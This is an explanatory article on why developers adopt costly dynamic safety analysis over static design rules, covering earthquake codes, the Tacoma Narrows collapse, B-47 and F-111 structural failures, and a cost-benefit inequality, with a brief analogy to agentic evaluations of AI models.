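# What makes developers adopt costly dynamic safety analysis before deployment

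## Static design rules and dynamic analysis

Engineers can judge whether a design is safe by checking it against a static design rule or by carrying out a dynamic safety analysis. A static design rule is a fixed requirement, such as a minimum wall thickness, that someone can verify from the drawings or by applying one steady load, without following the system's behaviour through time. In a dynamic safety analysis, engineers simulate or physically test how the system behaves from moment to moment under realistic or extreme conditions, for example by driving a car into a concrete barrier.

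Dynamic analysis costs far more than applying static design rules, and most fields adopted it late and only for some products. There are four possible explanations for why a developer (the property company, car maker or AI firm that pays for a design and puts it into use) would pay for it. Disasters may force the change, or better data and tools may make the analysis feasible. The analysis may also let the developer build something profitable that the static rules forbid, or laws and buyers may require it. Earthquake engineering illustrates the choice well because the same building codes include both methods, and an engineer can apply both to the same building.

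### A constant push and a moving ground

An earthquake moves the ground under a building, and the building's own mass resists the movement. The static rule replaces all of this with one constant sideways push:

V = C · W

V is the total sideways force the building must be able to resist, W is its weight, and C is a coefficient set by the code. Engineers call V an equivalent static force, or the base shear, because all of it passes through the base. Rudra and Ghosh's *Evaluation of ASCE 7‑22 Equivalent Lateral Force Procedures* defines the coefficient the same way for the current US standard on structural loads, as the design base shear divided by the weight. For most of the twentieth century, C was about 0.1 in most countries, a figure that dates back to Italian rules of 1909. This early formula does not account for how long the shaking lasts, how fast the ground moves back and forth, or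 how stiff the building is.

Response history analysis, the full dynamic method, starts from Newton's second law. For the simplest model, a single mass on top of a flexible column, the equation of motion is

m·ü + c·u̇ + k·u = −m·a(t)

- m is the mass.
- u is the sideways displacement of the mass relative to the ground; u̇ is its velocity and ü its acceleration, also relative to the ground.
- c is the damping, a friction-like resistance that drains energy from the motion.
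- k is the stiffness, the force it takes to push the mass sideways by one unit of distance.
- a(t) is the acceleration of the ground at time t, from a recorded or simulated earthquake.

The minus sign reflects the mass lagging behind the ground. When the ground jerks left, the building leans right relative to it. A computer works through the record in small steps and solves for u at each one. The structural engineer Graham Powell, in *Nonlinear dynamic analysis capabilities and limitations*, gives timings for a 20-second earthquake divided into 1,000 steps of 0.02 seconds. At any instant the column carries a force of k·u, and to stay undamaged the structure must be strong enough to carry the largest force in the whole record. A realistic model has many masses and moves in three dimensions. In a nonlinear analysis, the stiffness also changes as members crack and yield.

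A building's response to ground motion depends heavily on its natural period, the time it takes to sway once back and forth after a single push. In the simple model, the period is T = 2π√(m/k), where m is mass and k is stiffness, so a stiffer building of the same mass has a shorter period. A very stiff building moves with the ground and undergoes roughly the same acceleration, while a very flexible one stays almost in place as the ground moves beneath it. Between these extremes, the ground may push in time with the building's sway, which makes the motion build up.

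In an illustrative example with round numbers, two buildings each weigh 10,000 kN, and engineers have designed both for C = 0.1. Weight is mass times g, the acceleration of gravity, so a mass with a peak sideways acceleration of 0.9 g needs a sideways force of 0.9 times its weight.

| | Stiff building | Flexible building |
|---|---|---|
| Natural period | 0.5 s | 3 s |
| Design force under the static rule | 1,000 kN | 1,000 kN |
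| Peak acceleration of the mass in the shaking | 0.9 g | 0.2 g |
| Force if the structure stays elastic | 9,000 kN | 2,000 kN |
| Peak sway | about 6 cm | about 45 cm |

The same rule gives the stiff building a ninth of the strength it would need to stay undamaged, and gives the flexible building half of what it would need. The rule also doesn't account for sway. The flexible building is under far less force than the stiff one but moves eight times as far, and this movement damages the parts that connect one floor to the next. *NEHRP Recommended Seismic Provisions for New Buildings and Other Structures* (2020), published by FEMA, the US emergency management agency, gives walls, cladding and stairways as examples.

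### Why buildings designed by the rule often survive

Many buildings like these two have survived strong earthquakes even though these figures imply they would collapse, largely because they yielded. The 9,000 kN is the elastic force, which the structure would experience only if it never yielded. Once a well-made steel beam begins to yield, the force in it nearly stops rising, and each further cycle of bending turns some of the shaking's energy into heat. The building may be damaged beyond repair, but it stays standing. This works only if the members are ductile, meaning they can deform a long way before they break, unlike a brittle column, which snaps.

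The rest comes from spare strength. Designers round sizes up, steel is usually stronger than its specification, and the older codes kept stresses well below what the material could bear. Parts left out of the engineer's calculation also help. *Response History Analysis for the Design of New Buildings in the NEHRP* (Haselton, Fry and colleagues, 2017) notes that columns and floors meant only for vertical loads, along with nonstructural parts, sometimes add enough strength and stiffness to change the predicted response. An owner could in principle pay for a building that never yields, but an article in STRUCTURE magazine calls that approach valid but economically impractical, because the design would cost far more than a competitor's.

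Code writers later put both the period and the yielding into the static rule itself. The version that Vukazich, in *Earthquake Loads and the IBC Seismic Force Procedure*, teaches to engineering students has two branches:

V = I·S_DS·W / R for periods up to S_D1/S_DS

V = I·S_D1·W / (R·T) for longer periods

S_DS and S_D1 are the site's design accelerations, as fractions of g, for short-period buildings and for buildings with a one-second period. I is an importance factor, higher for a hospital than for a shop. R is a reduction factor for yielding and spare strength, ranging from about 1.5 for brittle systems to 8 for the most ductile.

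With S_DS = 0.9 and S_D1 = 0.6, the formula reproduces the example's accelerations of 0.9 g at 0.5 seconds and 0.2 g at 3 seconds. If I = 1 and R = 8, the design forces are 1,125 kN and 250 kN. The old rule of a tenth of the weight was therefore close for a stiff, ductile building. For a stiff building with R = 1.5, the force would be 6,000 kN, and the old rule was far too low. In practice, a code minimum may override the 250 kN figure. Haselton and colleagues report that such minimums control the design of many tall buildings and rest on historic precedent with limited verification.

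A modern static rule therefore incorporates a good deal of dynamic analysis. FEMA's 2020 provisions give design accelerations at 22 periods from 0 to 10 seconds, which a designer obtains from a government web service by entering the latitude, longitude and soil type. Specialists have done the dynamic calculations once, for idealised buildings, and later designers look up the results. The formula still cannot be used to determine the order in which the parts of a particular building will fail.

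Developers can also adopt a cheaper, more limited kind of dynamic analysis, such as modal analysis. In a worked example, FEMA analyses one 12-storey steel frame using the static procedure, modal analysis, and time-history analysis with three recorded ground motions. Modal analysis splits the motion into the building's natural patterns of vibration, finds the peak of each and combines the peaks. Powell points out that the method depends on adding separate responses together, which is no longer valid once the structure yields.

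### What static rules do well

An engineer can work out V in minutes from a building's weight and location and a few facts about its structure. Two engineers working on the same building will get the same figure. A building official with no training in dynamics can repeat the calculation and find a mistake, and a designer who wants a convenient answer has few inputs to adjust. Although the STRUCTURE magazine article describes it as somewhat ironic that engineers still use powerful modern software to calculate static forces in virtually the same way as they did with slide rules, the old method is an advantage for the official who has to check the result.

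According to the same article, surveys after major earthquakes suggest that traditional methods can give satisfactory performance. FEMA reports that in the 2010 Chilean earthquake, industrial tanks and pressure vessels designed to modern codes kept their contents although the ground motion exceeded the design level. This is evidence for modern codes as a whole, including their rules on how to detail joints and reinforcement, more than for the force formula alone. FEMA adds that it may be difficult to demonstrate such good performance by analysis. The engineering consultancy E2G's *Updates to ASCE 7 and the Impact on Equipment Standards* reports that the current US standard lets engineers use the static procedure for any type of structure without restriction.

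Analysts can get consistent results from a method and still all be wrong. Powell concedes that dynamic results vary more from one analyst to another, but he calls the consistency of linear methods illusory because they leave out yielding, which determines what happens in a strong earthquake. He still accepts that linear methods may be sufficient for new buildings. These two views are compatible if designers of new buildings choose ductile, regular layouts whose behaviour varies little. The case for the static rule is weaker for unusual or old buildings.

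### What dynamic analysis costs

Dynamic analysis first requires data. The US procedure that Haselton and colleagues describe calls for eleven ground motions and a three-dimensional model, and the engineer must specify how each member that might yield will weaken under repeated loading. Powell calls the choice of ground motions "a bit of a black art". Engineers also need laboratory evidence on how members behave close to complete failure, but it is often missing. Researchers usually end a test once the specimen's strength has fallen to about 80 per cent of its peak, because continuing to complete failure can exceed the range of the apparatus or wreck it. Analysts then use tabulated limits, and Haselton and colleagues find that the statistical basis of those limits differs between materials.

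Modelling takes skilled labour. According to Powell, defining the properties of the components is often most of the work, and it depends less on mathematical skill than on a feel for how real members behave when they yield. Computer time also grows with the size of the building and the strength of the shaking. If the design fails, the remedy is less obvious than under a static rule, where the engineer can often just strengthen the weak member. With nonlinear analysis, the design may need more strength, more ductility or some other change, and the engineer has to rerun the analysis after each attempt.

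Eleven runs without a collapse do not establish that a building meets the goal in US codes, which is at most a 10 per cent chance of collapse, for an ordinary building, in the most severe shaking the codes cover. That 10 per cent includes every source of uncertainty, whereas repeated runs of one model capture only the differences between ground motions. Haselton and colleagues put the chance of collapse in any single run at 2.7 per cent for a building that just meets the goal. The chance of at least one collapse in eleven runs is then 1 − 0.973¹¹, or about 26 per cent, so a rule that allowed no collapses would reject many adequate buildings. A building with twice the permitted risk would still have a 30 per cent chance of showing no collapse. These figures assume a wide spread among the ground-motion records. If engineers match the records closely to a target, even one collapse is strong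 evidence of a weak design. The procedure also relies on limits on sway and on the demands on individual members.

An outsider cannot check a nonlinear response history analysis by hand. Haselton and colleagues state that every code, standard or guideline that has permitted this analysis has also required peer review, in which independent experts examine the work before the authority approves the design. Seemingly minor choices about damping or the scaling of ground motions can change the predictions substantially, and the provisions leave much to the engineer's judgement. Many building departments also lack the expertise to review such calculations. The reviewers examine the safety goals, the ground motions, the model and the drawings, then send the authority a letter recording any disagreements they could not settle. The authority must resolve these, if necessary by finding more reviewers.

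All this takes time and is in addition to the ordinary code calculation, which the US procedure still requires. Haselton and colleagues expect designers to submit their goals and methods early, so that reviewers can object before much work is done. Early submission also makes it harder for designers to run extra ground motions and show the reviewer only the favourable ones.

### Physical tests

Dynamic safety analysis can be a physical test instead of a calculation. Engineers put a scale model of a tower in a wind tunnel and measure how the forces on it fluctuate. In a crash test, they drive a real car into a barrier and record what happens to instrumented dummies. The corresponding static checks would be whether the façade can withstand a fixed wind pressure and whether the door beam has the required strength.

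Earthquake codes also call for physical tests, mostly of equipment. FEMA's provisions require direct testing or detailed analysis to show that equipment an essential facility depends on will work after shaking. Engineers know from experience that some components keep working as long as they stay in place, while others need a test. FEMA also describes a limit of testing parts one at a time, since an emergency generator can fail because of its battery, fuel line or muffler, and a single broken pipe can flood a critical area.

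Other tests begin with the finished structure. Dwiddar (2017), in *Structural dynamics and engineers*, describes London's Millennium Bridge, which was so slender that its natural frequency matched the rhythm of pedestrians. It vibrated under them until engineers studied the problem and added dampers. An analysis that treated the crowd as a steady weight would not have revealed this problem, and Dwiddar stresses that engineers have to measure such loads on actual structures before they can model them. The AI equivalent of a dynamic test is an agentic evaluation, in which testers observe a model over time as it uses tools to carry out a multi-step task.

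### When a developer gains from the analysis

A simple inequality helps to keep the four explanations apart. It is this reference's own bookkeeping device and not a published model. A developer gains from the analysis when

C < s·Δp·L + G + F

C now stands for the cost of the analysis, including the review and the delay, rather than the earthquake coefficient. Δp is how much the analysis reduces the chance of failure, L is the loss a failure would cause to everyone, and s is the share of L the developer bears. G is what the analysis lets the developer build or save. F is what the developer forfeits by skipping the analysis, such as a permit or a contract.

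In another invented example, an analysis costs $1 million and lowers the chance of a $200 million failure from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, so it prevents $2 million of expected loss. If the developer bears 30 per cent of any loss, its share of the benefit is only $600,000, and it will decline the analysis even though the benefit to society as a whole exceeds the cost. The developer would reverse that decision if the analysis also saved it $500,000 on steel. It would also do so to obtain a permit worth more than the $400,000 shortfall, if the authority withholds the permit from developers who skip the analysis.

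The developer has to guess Δp before the analysis begins, and the chance of failure falls only if someone changes the design in response to the results. Δp can even be negative, because nonlinear methods generally carry less built-in safety margin than simpler ones and call for less remedial work on existing buildings. Powell says that engineers use nonlinear methods mostly for retrofit, where the savings can justify the cost of the analysis. For new construction, the American Institute of Steel Construction's *PEER releases updated tall building seismic design guide* reports that tall buildings designed under performance-based guidelines typically depart from one or more code requirements. In both cases, part of G may come from a smaller safety margin, so adopting dynamic analysis does not necessarily make a developer's product safer.

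| Explanation | Term it stresses | What should follow if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Disasters force the change | Δp·L, as the developer estimates it | Adoption soon after a failure, even at an unchanged cost |
| Data, tools and skills decide it | C, and how much of Δp the analysis can deliver | Adoption when the analysis becomes practicable, with or without a disaster |
| Developers want what it lets them build | G | Adoption first for products that the static rule forbids or makes expensive |
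| Laws and buyers must demand it | F, and s through liability | Adoption where the demand applies, and little beyond it |

Liability and compulsion are easy to confuse. Damages that a developer pays after a failure raise s, while a penalty for skipping the analysis raises F even if nothing fails. The terms also change together in practice. A collapse can raise a developer's estimate of the danger and, in the same year, lead legislators to require the analysis, so the date of adoption alone often fits more than one explanation.

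## The view that disasters force the change

Henry Petroski, a professor of civil engineering and history at Duke University, made the best-known argument that engineers change their methods only after a disaster. He drew most of his evidence from bridges.

### How success uses up a safety margin

Petroski's *Patterns of Failure*, published in the magazine of the steel construction institute AISC (2006), describes how engineers build on a working design by making the next one longer, taller or more economical. Every design leaves out some effects because they were too small to matter in earlier structures. The safety margin covers those effects and anything else the engineers do not know. As engineers extend the design and trim the margin, a neglected effect can grow until the margin no longer covers it. The structure then fails, and engineers pay to study an effect they had seen no reason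 to study before.

In this view, a run of successes lowers the developer's estimate of the danger while the real danger rises. Petroski blames hubris and complacency, which he thinks have not changed since ancient times, and he does not expect better computer models to end failures. Petroski (1995), in *Case Histories and the Study of Structural Failures*, adds that engineers seem to have paid the least attention to past failures during long periods of technical progress, such as in bridge building from the 1840s to the 1930s.

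Much of this argument builds on a 1977 doctoral thesis by Paul Sibly, who studied four types of large metal bridge that ended in collapse. Petroski retells the cases in American Scientist (2004). The railway bridge over the River Dee, with a span of almost 100 feet, was the longest of its cast-iron type. The government inspector disliked the design and more or less conceded that he passed it in 1846 because so many similar bridges were standing. It fell the next year. The Tay Bridge in Scotland blew down in 1879 with a train on it. Its engineer had assumed a maximum wind force barely a fifth of what the storm may have produced. The Quebec Bridge, planned as the longest cantilever in the world, collapsed during construction in 1907 and killed 75 of the 86 workers on it. The fourth, the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, collapsed in 1940.

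Sibly and his adviser, Alastair Walker, noticed that the failures were about 30 years apart. Discover magazine lists a fifth failure, the West Gate Bridge in Melbourne in 1970. It also reports Petroski's explanation that a new generation of engineers takes about 30 years to emerge and then ignores the old lessons.

The cycle is weaker evidence than the individual cases. Sibly set out to study failures that came from extending existing practice to new situations, so the bridges he chose were bound to fit that pattern, and a list of collapses leaves out similarly extended designs that did not fail. Petroski used the cycle to predict a failure around 2000, most likely of a cable-stayed bridge. The prediction is hard to prove wrong because it has been matched to different events. When no cable-stayed bridge fell, Petroski proposed that the predicted failure was the swaying of London's Millennium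 Bridge, which did not collapse. Discover suggested instead that the failure had come seven years late.

Engineers' responses to each collapse bear more directly on the choice between static and dynamic methods. After the Tay disaster, they designed truss bridges for much stronger winds, and the builders of the nearby Forth Bridge made it massive enough to restore public confidence. After Quebec, they turned to suspension bridges for the longest spans. The response to Tay raised a static requirement, and the response to Quebec avoided a type of structure. Neither required engineers to analyze how a bridge moves over time, but the response to Tacoma Narrows did.

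### The Tacoma Narrows Bridge

The bridge opened in Washington State in the summer of 1940. Clark Eldridge, a state engineer, had first designed a deck stiffened by a truss 25 feet deep. The consultant Leon Moisseiff replaced the truss with solid girders 8 feet deep. He relied on deflection theory, which accounts for how loaded cables resist changes of shape and so allows a lighter deck. Eldridge later recalled assurances that the girders would be practical and cheaper.

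On the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, the girders' depth was 1/350 of the length of the main span. The deck's width was 1/72 of that length, a ratio that the Washington State Department of Transportation's *Lessons from the failure of a great machine* calls unprecedented. The deck was already rising and falling during construction. After the bridge opened, the owners tried several remedies, and F. B. Farquharson, an engineering professor, tested models in a wind tunnel. These tests began before the collapse, so visible movement was enough to prompt a dynamic study of this one bridge, though not to close it. According to STRUCTURE's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940*, nobody believed the bridge was unsafe, despite the galloping.

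On the morning of 7 November, in winds of 38 to 42 miles per hour, Farquharson filmed the deck moving in waves at 38 cycles a minute. The motion then slowed to 12 cycles a minute and changed to a twist, tilting the roadway 45 degrees one way and then the other. The authorities closed the bridge shortly after 10 o'clock. About an hour later most of the main span fell into Puget Sound. The three people on the bridge when the twisting began had crawled to safety.

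Engineers still disagree about parts of the explanation, but WSDOT gives the main one as torsional flutter, a twisting motion that feeds itself. A simplified equation shows why a static calculation could not reveal it:

m·ü + (c − b)·u̇ + k·u = 0

- u is the angle by which the deck twists; u̇ and ü are the rate of twisting and its acceleration.
- m is the deck's inertia against turning.
- c is the damping and k the stiffness against twisting.
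- b represents the air's push in the direction in which the deck is already turning, and it grows with the wind speed.

A twist dies away while b is smaller than c, but once b is larger, each swing is bigger than the last, even in a steady wind, until something breaks. A static wind check compares the bridge's strength and stiffness with one constant push. It includes neither b nor c, so a bridge can pass the check and still be unstable.

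The federal government appointed three leading engineers, Othmar Ammann, Theodore von Kármán and Glenn Woodruff, to investigate. They became known as the Carmody Board, after the official who received their report in March 1941. They concluded that the bridge could safely resist all the static forces that designers usually considered, including wind, and that oscillation had destroyed it. They wrote that the usual static criteria for rigidity "do not necessarily apply to dynamic forces". They called for further experiments on the aerodynamics of suspension bridges, including, according to WSDOT, wind-tunnel tests of model bridges. They also found that the two federal agencies behind the project had been entirely justified in trusting the consultants' reputation.

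One of the Board's conclusions fits Petroski's account less well. The Board had no doubt that engineers already knew enough to design a safe suspension bridge of any practicable span, and it expected further research to make such bridges more economical. A deep, heavy deck avoids most of the problem with wind. According to WSDOT, leading bridge engineers who have studied Eldridge's original design believe that a bridge built to it would still be standing. The replacement bridge, which opened in October 1950, has trusses 33 feet deep and, according to STRUCTURE, resembles the suspension bridges built before the deflection theory, except for the open grates in its deck. After the collapse, an owner could return to heavy decks or pay for aerodynamic tests and keep the deck slender. Owners had a reason to choose the tests besides fear of another collapse, because a slender deck saved money on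 steel.

Wind had also destroyed several suspension bridges in the nineteenth century. John Roebling studied those failures before he designed his own bridges, and he added diagonal stays to resist the wind. Twentieth-century designers considered the stays redundant and left them out. Four months after the Tacoma collapse, J. K. Finch, a professor at Columbia University, published a review of more than a century of such failures and concluded that the profession had forgotten them. The last major one had occurred in 1889, at Niagara. This supports Petroski on complacency, but it also means that the earlier disasters had produced a precaution, which lasted only as long as engineers remembered the reason for it.

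The response to Tacoma lasted longer because it included permanent institutions. According to the Federal Highway Administration, an advisory board coordinated research on suspension bridges, and the agency's predecessor surveyed the country's wind tunnels for a suitable one. The predecessor found that building its own would be cheaper and quicker, and it built one in Virginia during the 1950s. WSDOT says wind-tunnel testing of bridges is now commonplace and that the government requires it for every bridge built with federal money. The claim about the requirement is probably more accurate for long spans than for ordinary highway overpasses. Regular testing still took a decade or more to establish, and it depended partly on public money and a federal requirement.

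### The B-47 and metal fatigue

For about fifty years, aircraft makers demonstrated strength much as the Wright brothers had. They multiplied the expected loads by a factor of safety and showed by test that a complete airframe could bear the result. Negaard (1980), in *The History of the Aircraft Structural Integrity Program*, lists five uncertainties that this factor had to cover, including deterioration in service. Demand for faster and higher-flying aircraft used up more and more of this safety margin, while engineers made little progress in understanding deterioration.

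The US Air Force accepted the B-47, its main nuclear bomber of the 1950s, on the basis of a static test in 1950 and a later survey of flight loads. The tests showed that the structure could hold at least 150 per cent of its design limit load, the heaviest load the designers expected. They did not show whether the structure would resist fatigue, in which repeated loads, each far too small to break a part, start a crack and lengthen it. The Air Force had not specified how many hours the aircraft should last.

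The B-47's gross weight had grown from 125,000 pounds in the prototype to 206,700 in the B-47E. From late 1957 crews also flew it at low altitude, where the air is rougher, and practised violent pull-ups for releasing nuclear weapons. Laboratory scientists could tell that all this would shorten the aircraft's life, but not by how much or where it would fail. Negaard says that as long as the B-47 performed its missions, it was hard to justify the cost of a serious investigation. This is close to direct testimony that developers wait for a disaster.

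On 13 March 1958 two B-47s broke up in the air, one over Florida after 2,077 flying hours and one over Oklahoma after 2,418. Three more broke up by 15 April, all with fewer than 1,500 hours. Investigators attributed one of the five losses to a pilot who had exceeded the structural limits and the other four to fatigue.

The number of deaths does not explain why these accidents had such an effect. *The B-47's Deadly Dominance*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that 49 B-47s crashed in 1957 and 1958, from several causes, so the five break-ups were about a tenth of the crashes. Fatigue was also already a known problem. It had brought down a Martin 202 airliner in 1948 and two Comet airliners in 1954, and it had caused serious trouble in at least four types of Air Force aircraft between 1952 and 1955. After F-86 fighters lost wings, inspectors found cracked wing fittings on 515 aircraft.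 The Air Force responded to each of its cases by investigating that aircraft type, sometimes with a fatigue test, reinforcing the weak parts and carrying on.

In 1958 the Air Force stood to lose far more. The B-47 made up most of the US bomber force, no replacement was due until 1965, and the launch of Sputnik the previous autumn had already alarmed American planners. Unusually for a buyer, the Air Force would also suffer nearly all of the loss itself, so it had strong reason to consider the full danger once it believed the danger was real.

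Mechanics reinforced 1,622 aircraft at a cost of $62 million, or about $38,000 each. The project was named Milk Bottle after the shape of a 25-pound steel pin that the mechanics fitted where the wing joined the body. Everyone involved agreed that only cyclic tests, which apply repeated loads in the pattern of real missions, could show whether the repairs would last. Boeing, Douglas and the government's Langley laboratory each tested an aircraft.

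The tests soon revealed a weakness in the fuselage that the crashes had not shown. Engineers had thought the wing was the critical part. In August, after 1,275 simulated flight hours, two beams along the top of the fuselage broke in the aircraft tested at Boeing. The aircraft tested at Douglas developed the same cracks in September, and three days later inspectors found them in a B-47 in service. By November the engineers felt able to guarantee 3,000 flight hours. In *Effect of Aircraft Failures on USAF Structural Requirements*, Lincoln (2000) notes significant differences in the three sites' results although they applied almost the same loads, so a single test would have been an uncertain guide to the fleet.

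The larger change was to run such tests before a crisis. In June 1958 the Air Force began the Aircraft Structural Integrity Program, and a technical memorandum that month made the fatigue test a standard requirement for all aircraft. Until then engineers had used it mainly on types that had already shown trouble. The programme also required designers to analyse fatigue from the start and crews to record the loads on aircraft in service. The Wright Air Development Center, which led the technical work, asked for 149 more staff, over $1 million for the first year and about $3 million for each of the next three. The center's request totalled roughly $10 million, a sixth of the cost of the Milk Bottle repairs, but other commands had additional expenses.

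Negaard adds that acceptance was difficult to win, especially in the aircraft industry, where firms preferred methods they had long relied on. The programme's technical reports described what manufacturers should do but were not binding. The Air Force made compliance mandatory in a June 1969 regulation, eleven years after the crashes.

### The F-111 and damage tolerance

Under the 1958 rules, engineers tested an airframe for longer than any aircraft would fly and divided the result by a scatter factor, usually four, to allow for differences between aircraft. A fighter meant to fly 4,000 hours therefore had to survive 16,000 hours in the laboratory.

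The right factor depends on how widely the lives of identical parts vary. Engineers often describe those lives with a Weibull distribution, whose shape number α is larger when the lives cluster closely together. Suppose one airframe survives a test S times as long as the intended service life. To conclude with 90 per cent confidence that 99.9 per cent of the fleet will reach that life, S must satisfy

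S^α = ln(0.1) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,300

With α = 6, which is possible for aluminium, S is about 3.6. With α = 3, at the upper end for high-strength steel, it is about 13. The two percentages are illustrative, but Lincoln's values for S are nearly the same, 3.5 and 13.

The F-111 fighter-bomber carried its wing loads through a box of high-strength steel. Several test articles failed, and the manufacturer corrected each fault. A new wing box then reached 16,000 simulated hours. The Air Force divided that figure by a factor of four, allowed for test loads more severe than those expected in service, and took the result as proof of a 6,000-hour life. Dividing by 13 instead, with no allowance for the severe loads, would have supported a life of only about 1,200 hours.

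On 22 December 1969 an F-111 that had flown for about 100 hours lost a wing over Nevada, and both crew members died. Metallurgists found that a part had cracked while the manufacturer was forging and heat-treating it. Inspectors had examined the part with ultrasound, magnetic particles and X-rays, but missed the crack because of its position and the part's shape. No plausible scatter factor would have helped, because the laboratory had tested how a sound airframe wears out and this one was defective from the start.

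A dynamic test can therefore miss the most important effect, just as a static rule can. The Passerelle Solferino, a footbridge in Paris, had a similar problem. Before it opened in 1999, 150 people danced on it to a beat meant to reveal any dynamic weakness. It still swayed sideways on its opening day, and the authorities closed it. People push a bridge sideways at half the rate of their footsteps, and once the deck starts to move, they fall into step with it to keep their balance.

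The Air Force returned the F-111 to service with a new kind of test. Engineers cooled each aircraft to −40 °C and loaded it to its design limit. The reason for the cold follows from a standard formula for the size at which a crack suddenly runs through the metal:

a = (1/π) · (K / (Y·σ))²

Here a is the critical crack size, K the toughness of the steel, σ the stress, and Y a number that depends on the shape of the part. Cooling lowers K, and a 30 per cent drop, for example, would roughly halve the critical crack size. An aircraft that survives the load in the cold has no crack above that smaller size. In warmer air, any remaining crack must grow further before it becomes dangerous, and engineers can calculate how many flying hours that will take.

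By February 1972 the Air Force had tested 340 aircraft this way, and it repeated the test about every 1,500 flying hours. Over the following decades, eleven aircraft had major failures under the test load. Lincoln judges that each would have failed in flight sooner than the earlier fatigue tests had implied. The cold test applies a steady load, so it is closer to a static check than to a fatigue test. It is useful only when combined with a calculation of how cracks grow over time.

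The same reasoning became a general rule called damage tolerance. Designers must assume that a new aircraft already contains cracks, calculate how those cracks will grow, and show either that inspectors will find them in time or that the structure will survive them. The Air Force brought the approach into its structural standard in 1972 and issued detailed requirements in 1974, according to AFGROW's *Historical Perspective on Structural Integrity in the USAF*. Applying it to all the major aircraft in service took more than a million hours of work, or about 500 person-years, during the 1970s and 1980s.

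Lincoln, who worked for the Air Force, calls structural failures the primary factor in changing engineers' design rules. But he reports that the Air Force was already considering both damage tolerance and better statistical methods before the F-111 crash, which settled the choice between them. He adds that the Air Force would probably have dismissed the crash as a freak event if other aircraft had not been having problems too. This single disaster changed the rules because engineers had an alternative ready and other evidence supported the change.

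### Earthquakes that founded a discipline and earthquakes that did not

The main reply to Petroski's view comes from the history of earthquake engineering, where disasters are frequent enough to compare. In *Earthquakes That Have Initiated the Development of Earthquake Engineering*, Reitherman asks why some earthquakes established the discipline in a country while others, often larger, did not. He identifies three prerequisites: the earthquake must do great damage, civil engineering and seismology must already be advanced enough to build on, and there must be at least some political willingness to pass laws on earthquake-resistant construction.

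Each condition rules out some famous earthquakes. New Zealand's 1855 earthquake was stronger than the 1931 one that started the discipline there, but it struck when Wellington was a small town. The Lisbon earthquake of 1755 destroyed a capital, and builders responded with rules of thumb, such as embedding timber frames in masonry walls. They could not have done much more, because even in 1800 nobody could measure ground shaking or calculate the forces in a building's frame.

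China is the clearest exception to the idea that a disaster must come first. Earthquakes in 1920, 1927 and 1932 each killed at least 70,000 people there but did not establish earthquake engineering as a discipline. It began in the mid-1950s, with a research institute in Harbin in 1954 and a national plan in 1956. Reitherman finds no large, damaging earthquake in those years that could have prompted it, and the Tangshan disaster came two decades later, in 1976. The new communist government was adopting Soviet design rules, which included earthquake provisions, but the Soviet hazard maps did not cover China. Chinese engineers had to work out where the provisions should apply, since following them could raise construction costs by 10 per cent or more.

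Reitherman's third condition is harder to test than the other two, because it is hard to tell whether a government was willing to pass such laws except by whether it passed them. His American example also fits the condition badly. He treats the San Francisco earthquake of 1906 as the founding event in the United States, but acknowledges that no seismic provisions followed in the building code. San Francisco's engineers kept designing for a wind load, at times as low as 15 pounds per square foot, and relied on it to cover earthquakes as well.

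Both claims about San Francisco are true, because they concern different results. The earthquake changed careers and created institutions. Andrew Lawson at Berkeley and John Branner at Stanford, geologists who had worked mainly on other subjects, became leaders of earthquake research. Lawson's assistant Harry Wood, until then a mineralogist, later co-invented the seismograph whose records led Charles Richter to his magnitude scale. The Seismological Society of America was operating by the end of 1906. Insurers worried by the 1906 fire losses later paid for shaking-table experiments at MIT, during which Arthur Ruge had the idea for the modern electric strain gauge. Engineers in other fields came to depend on such gauges. For example, Huston's *Results of a Cyclic Load Test of an RB-47E Airplane* reports strain-gauge measurements from the B-47 at Langley.

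None of this required developers in San Francisco to analyse new buildings for earthquakes. California passed its first statewide requirements in 1933, 27 years after the San Francisco earthquake, following a much smaller one at Long Beach. The delay counts against the prediction that developers will adopt new methods soon after a failure, but it is compatible with the weaker claim that a disaster can start research that makes a later change possible.

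The laws that did follow earthquakes prescribed an equivalent static force, as in Italy after the Messina earthquake of 1908, Japan after 1923 and California after 1933. New Zealand's 1935 regulations did the same and changed little until the 1965 code first recognised that the problem was dynamic. Reitherman nevertheless gives such rules some credit for what came later, because once a code contained a number for the earthquake force, engineers had a reason to question it and researchers had a practical use for a better one.

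## The view that data, tools and skills decide it

Many engineers who used static rules knew that the rules were a substitute for something better. In 1930 the American engineer John Freeman traced the usual earthquake force, a tenth of the building's weight, to opinion and called it a product of the "guessometer". Tachu Naito, one of Japan's leading structural engineers, wrote that the figure had no scientific basis. Freeman understood that a building could sway in time with the ground, but he could not calculate the effect because nobody had yet recorded strong shaking close to its source.

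On this view, developers keep the static rule until data, tools and trained people make the better method practicable, and then they change without needing a disaster to persuade them. In the inequality C < s·Δp·L + G + F, these advances lower the cost C. They also raise Δp, because an analysis based on guesses does little to reduce the chance of failure. Reitherman proposes a weaker version of this idea, that a disaster can found a discipline only if seismology and civil engineering are already advanced enough. Earthquake codes are a good test because an engineer proposed dynamic analysis at the very start, and historians can date when the missing data, tools and skills each became available.

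### Messina and the choice of a static force

The earthquake of 28 December 1908 devastated Messina and the south of Calabria and killed tens of thousands of people. Within three weeks the Italian government appointed a panel of fourteen engineers, five of them professors. Modesto Panetti, who was mainly responsible for the panel's method, recognised that the problem was dynamic but thought a dynamic solution would be too complicated. The panel instead told designers to make the ground storey resist a sideways force of one-twelfth of the weight above it, and the upper storeys one-eighth. It took these figures mainly from a study of three timber-framed buildings that had survived. A royal decree made the method mandatory in April 1909.

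An engineer at a reinforced-concrete company worked out an alternative in the same year, as Sorrentino (2007), in *The Early Entrance of Dynamics in Earthquake Engineering*, describes. Arturo Danusso won the highest praise in two design competitions held after the earthquake, the first of which drew 214 entries. He treated a one-storey house as a mass on an elastic column and solved for its motion as the ground moved back and forth in a regular wave. For shaking that begins with a sudden jolt, he found

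μ = ρ² / (ρ − 1)

- μ is the peak acceleration of the mass divided by the peak acceleration of the ground.
- ρ is the building's natural frequency divided by the frequency of the shaking. The formula as written is for ρ above 1, which Danusso considered the practical range.

As ρ approaches 1, the building sways in time with the ground and μ grows without limit. The lowest value of μ is 4, at ρ = 2. Danusso therefore advised designers to assume four times the ground's acceleration, size the columns for that force, and check that ρ came out near 2. He also showed that the motion of a two-storey building combines the motions of two one-mass systems, the principle behind modal analysis.

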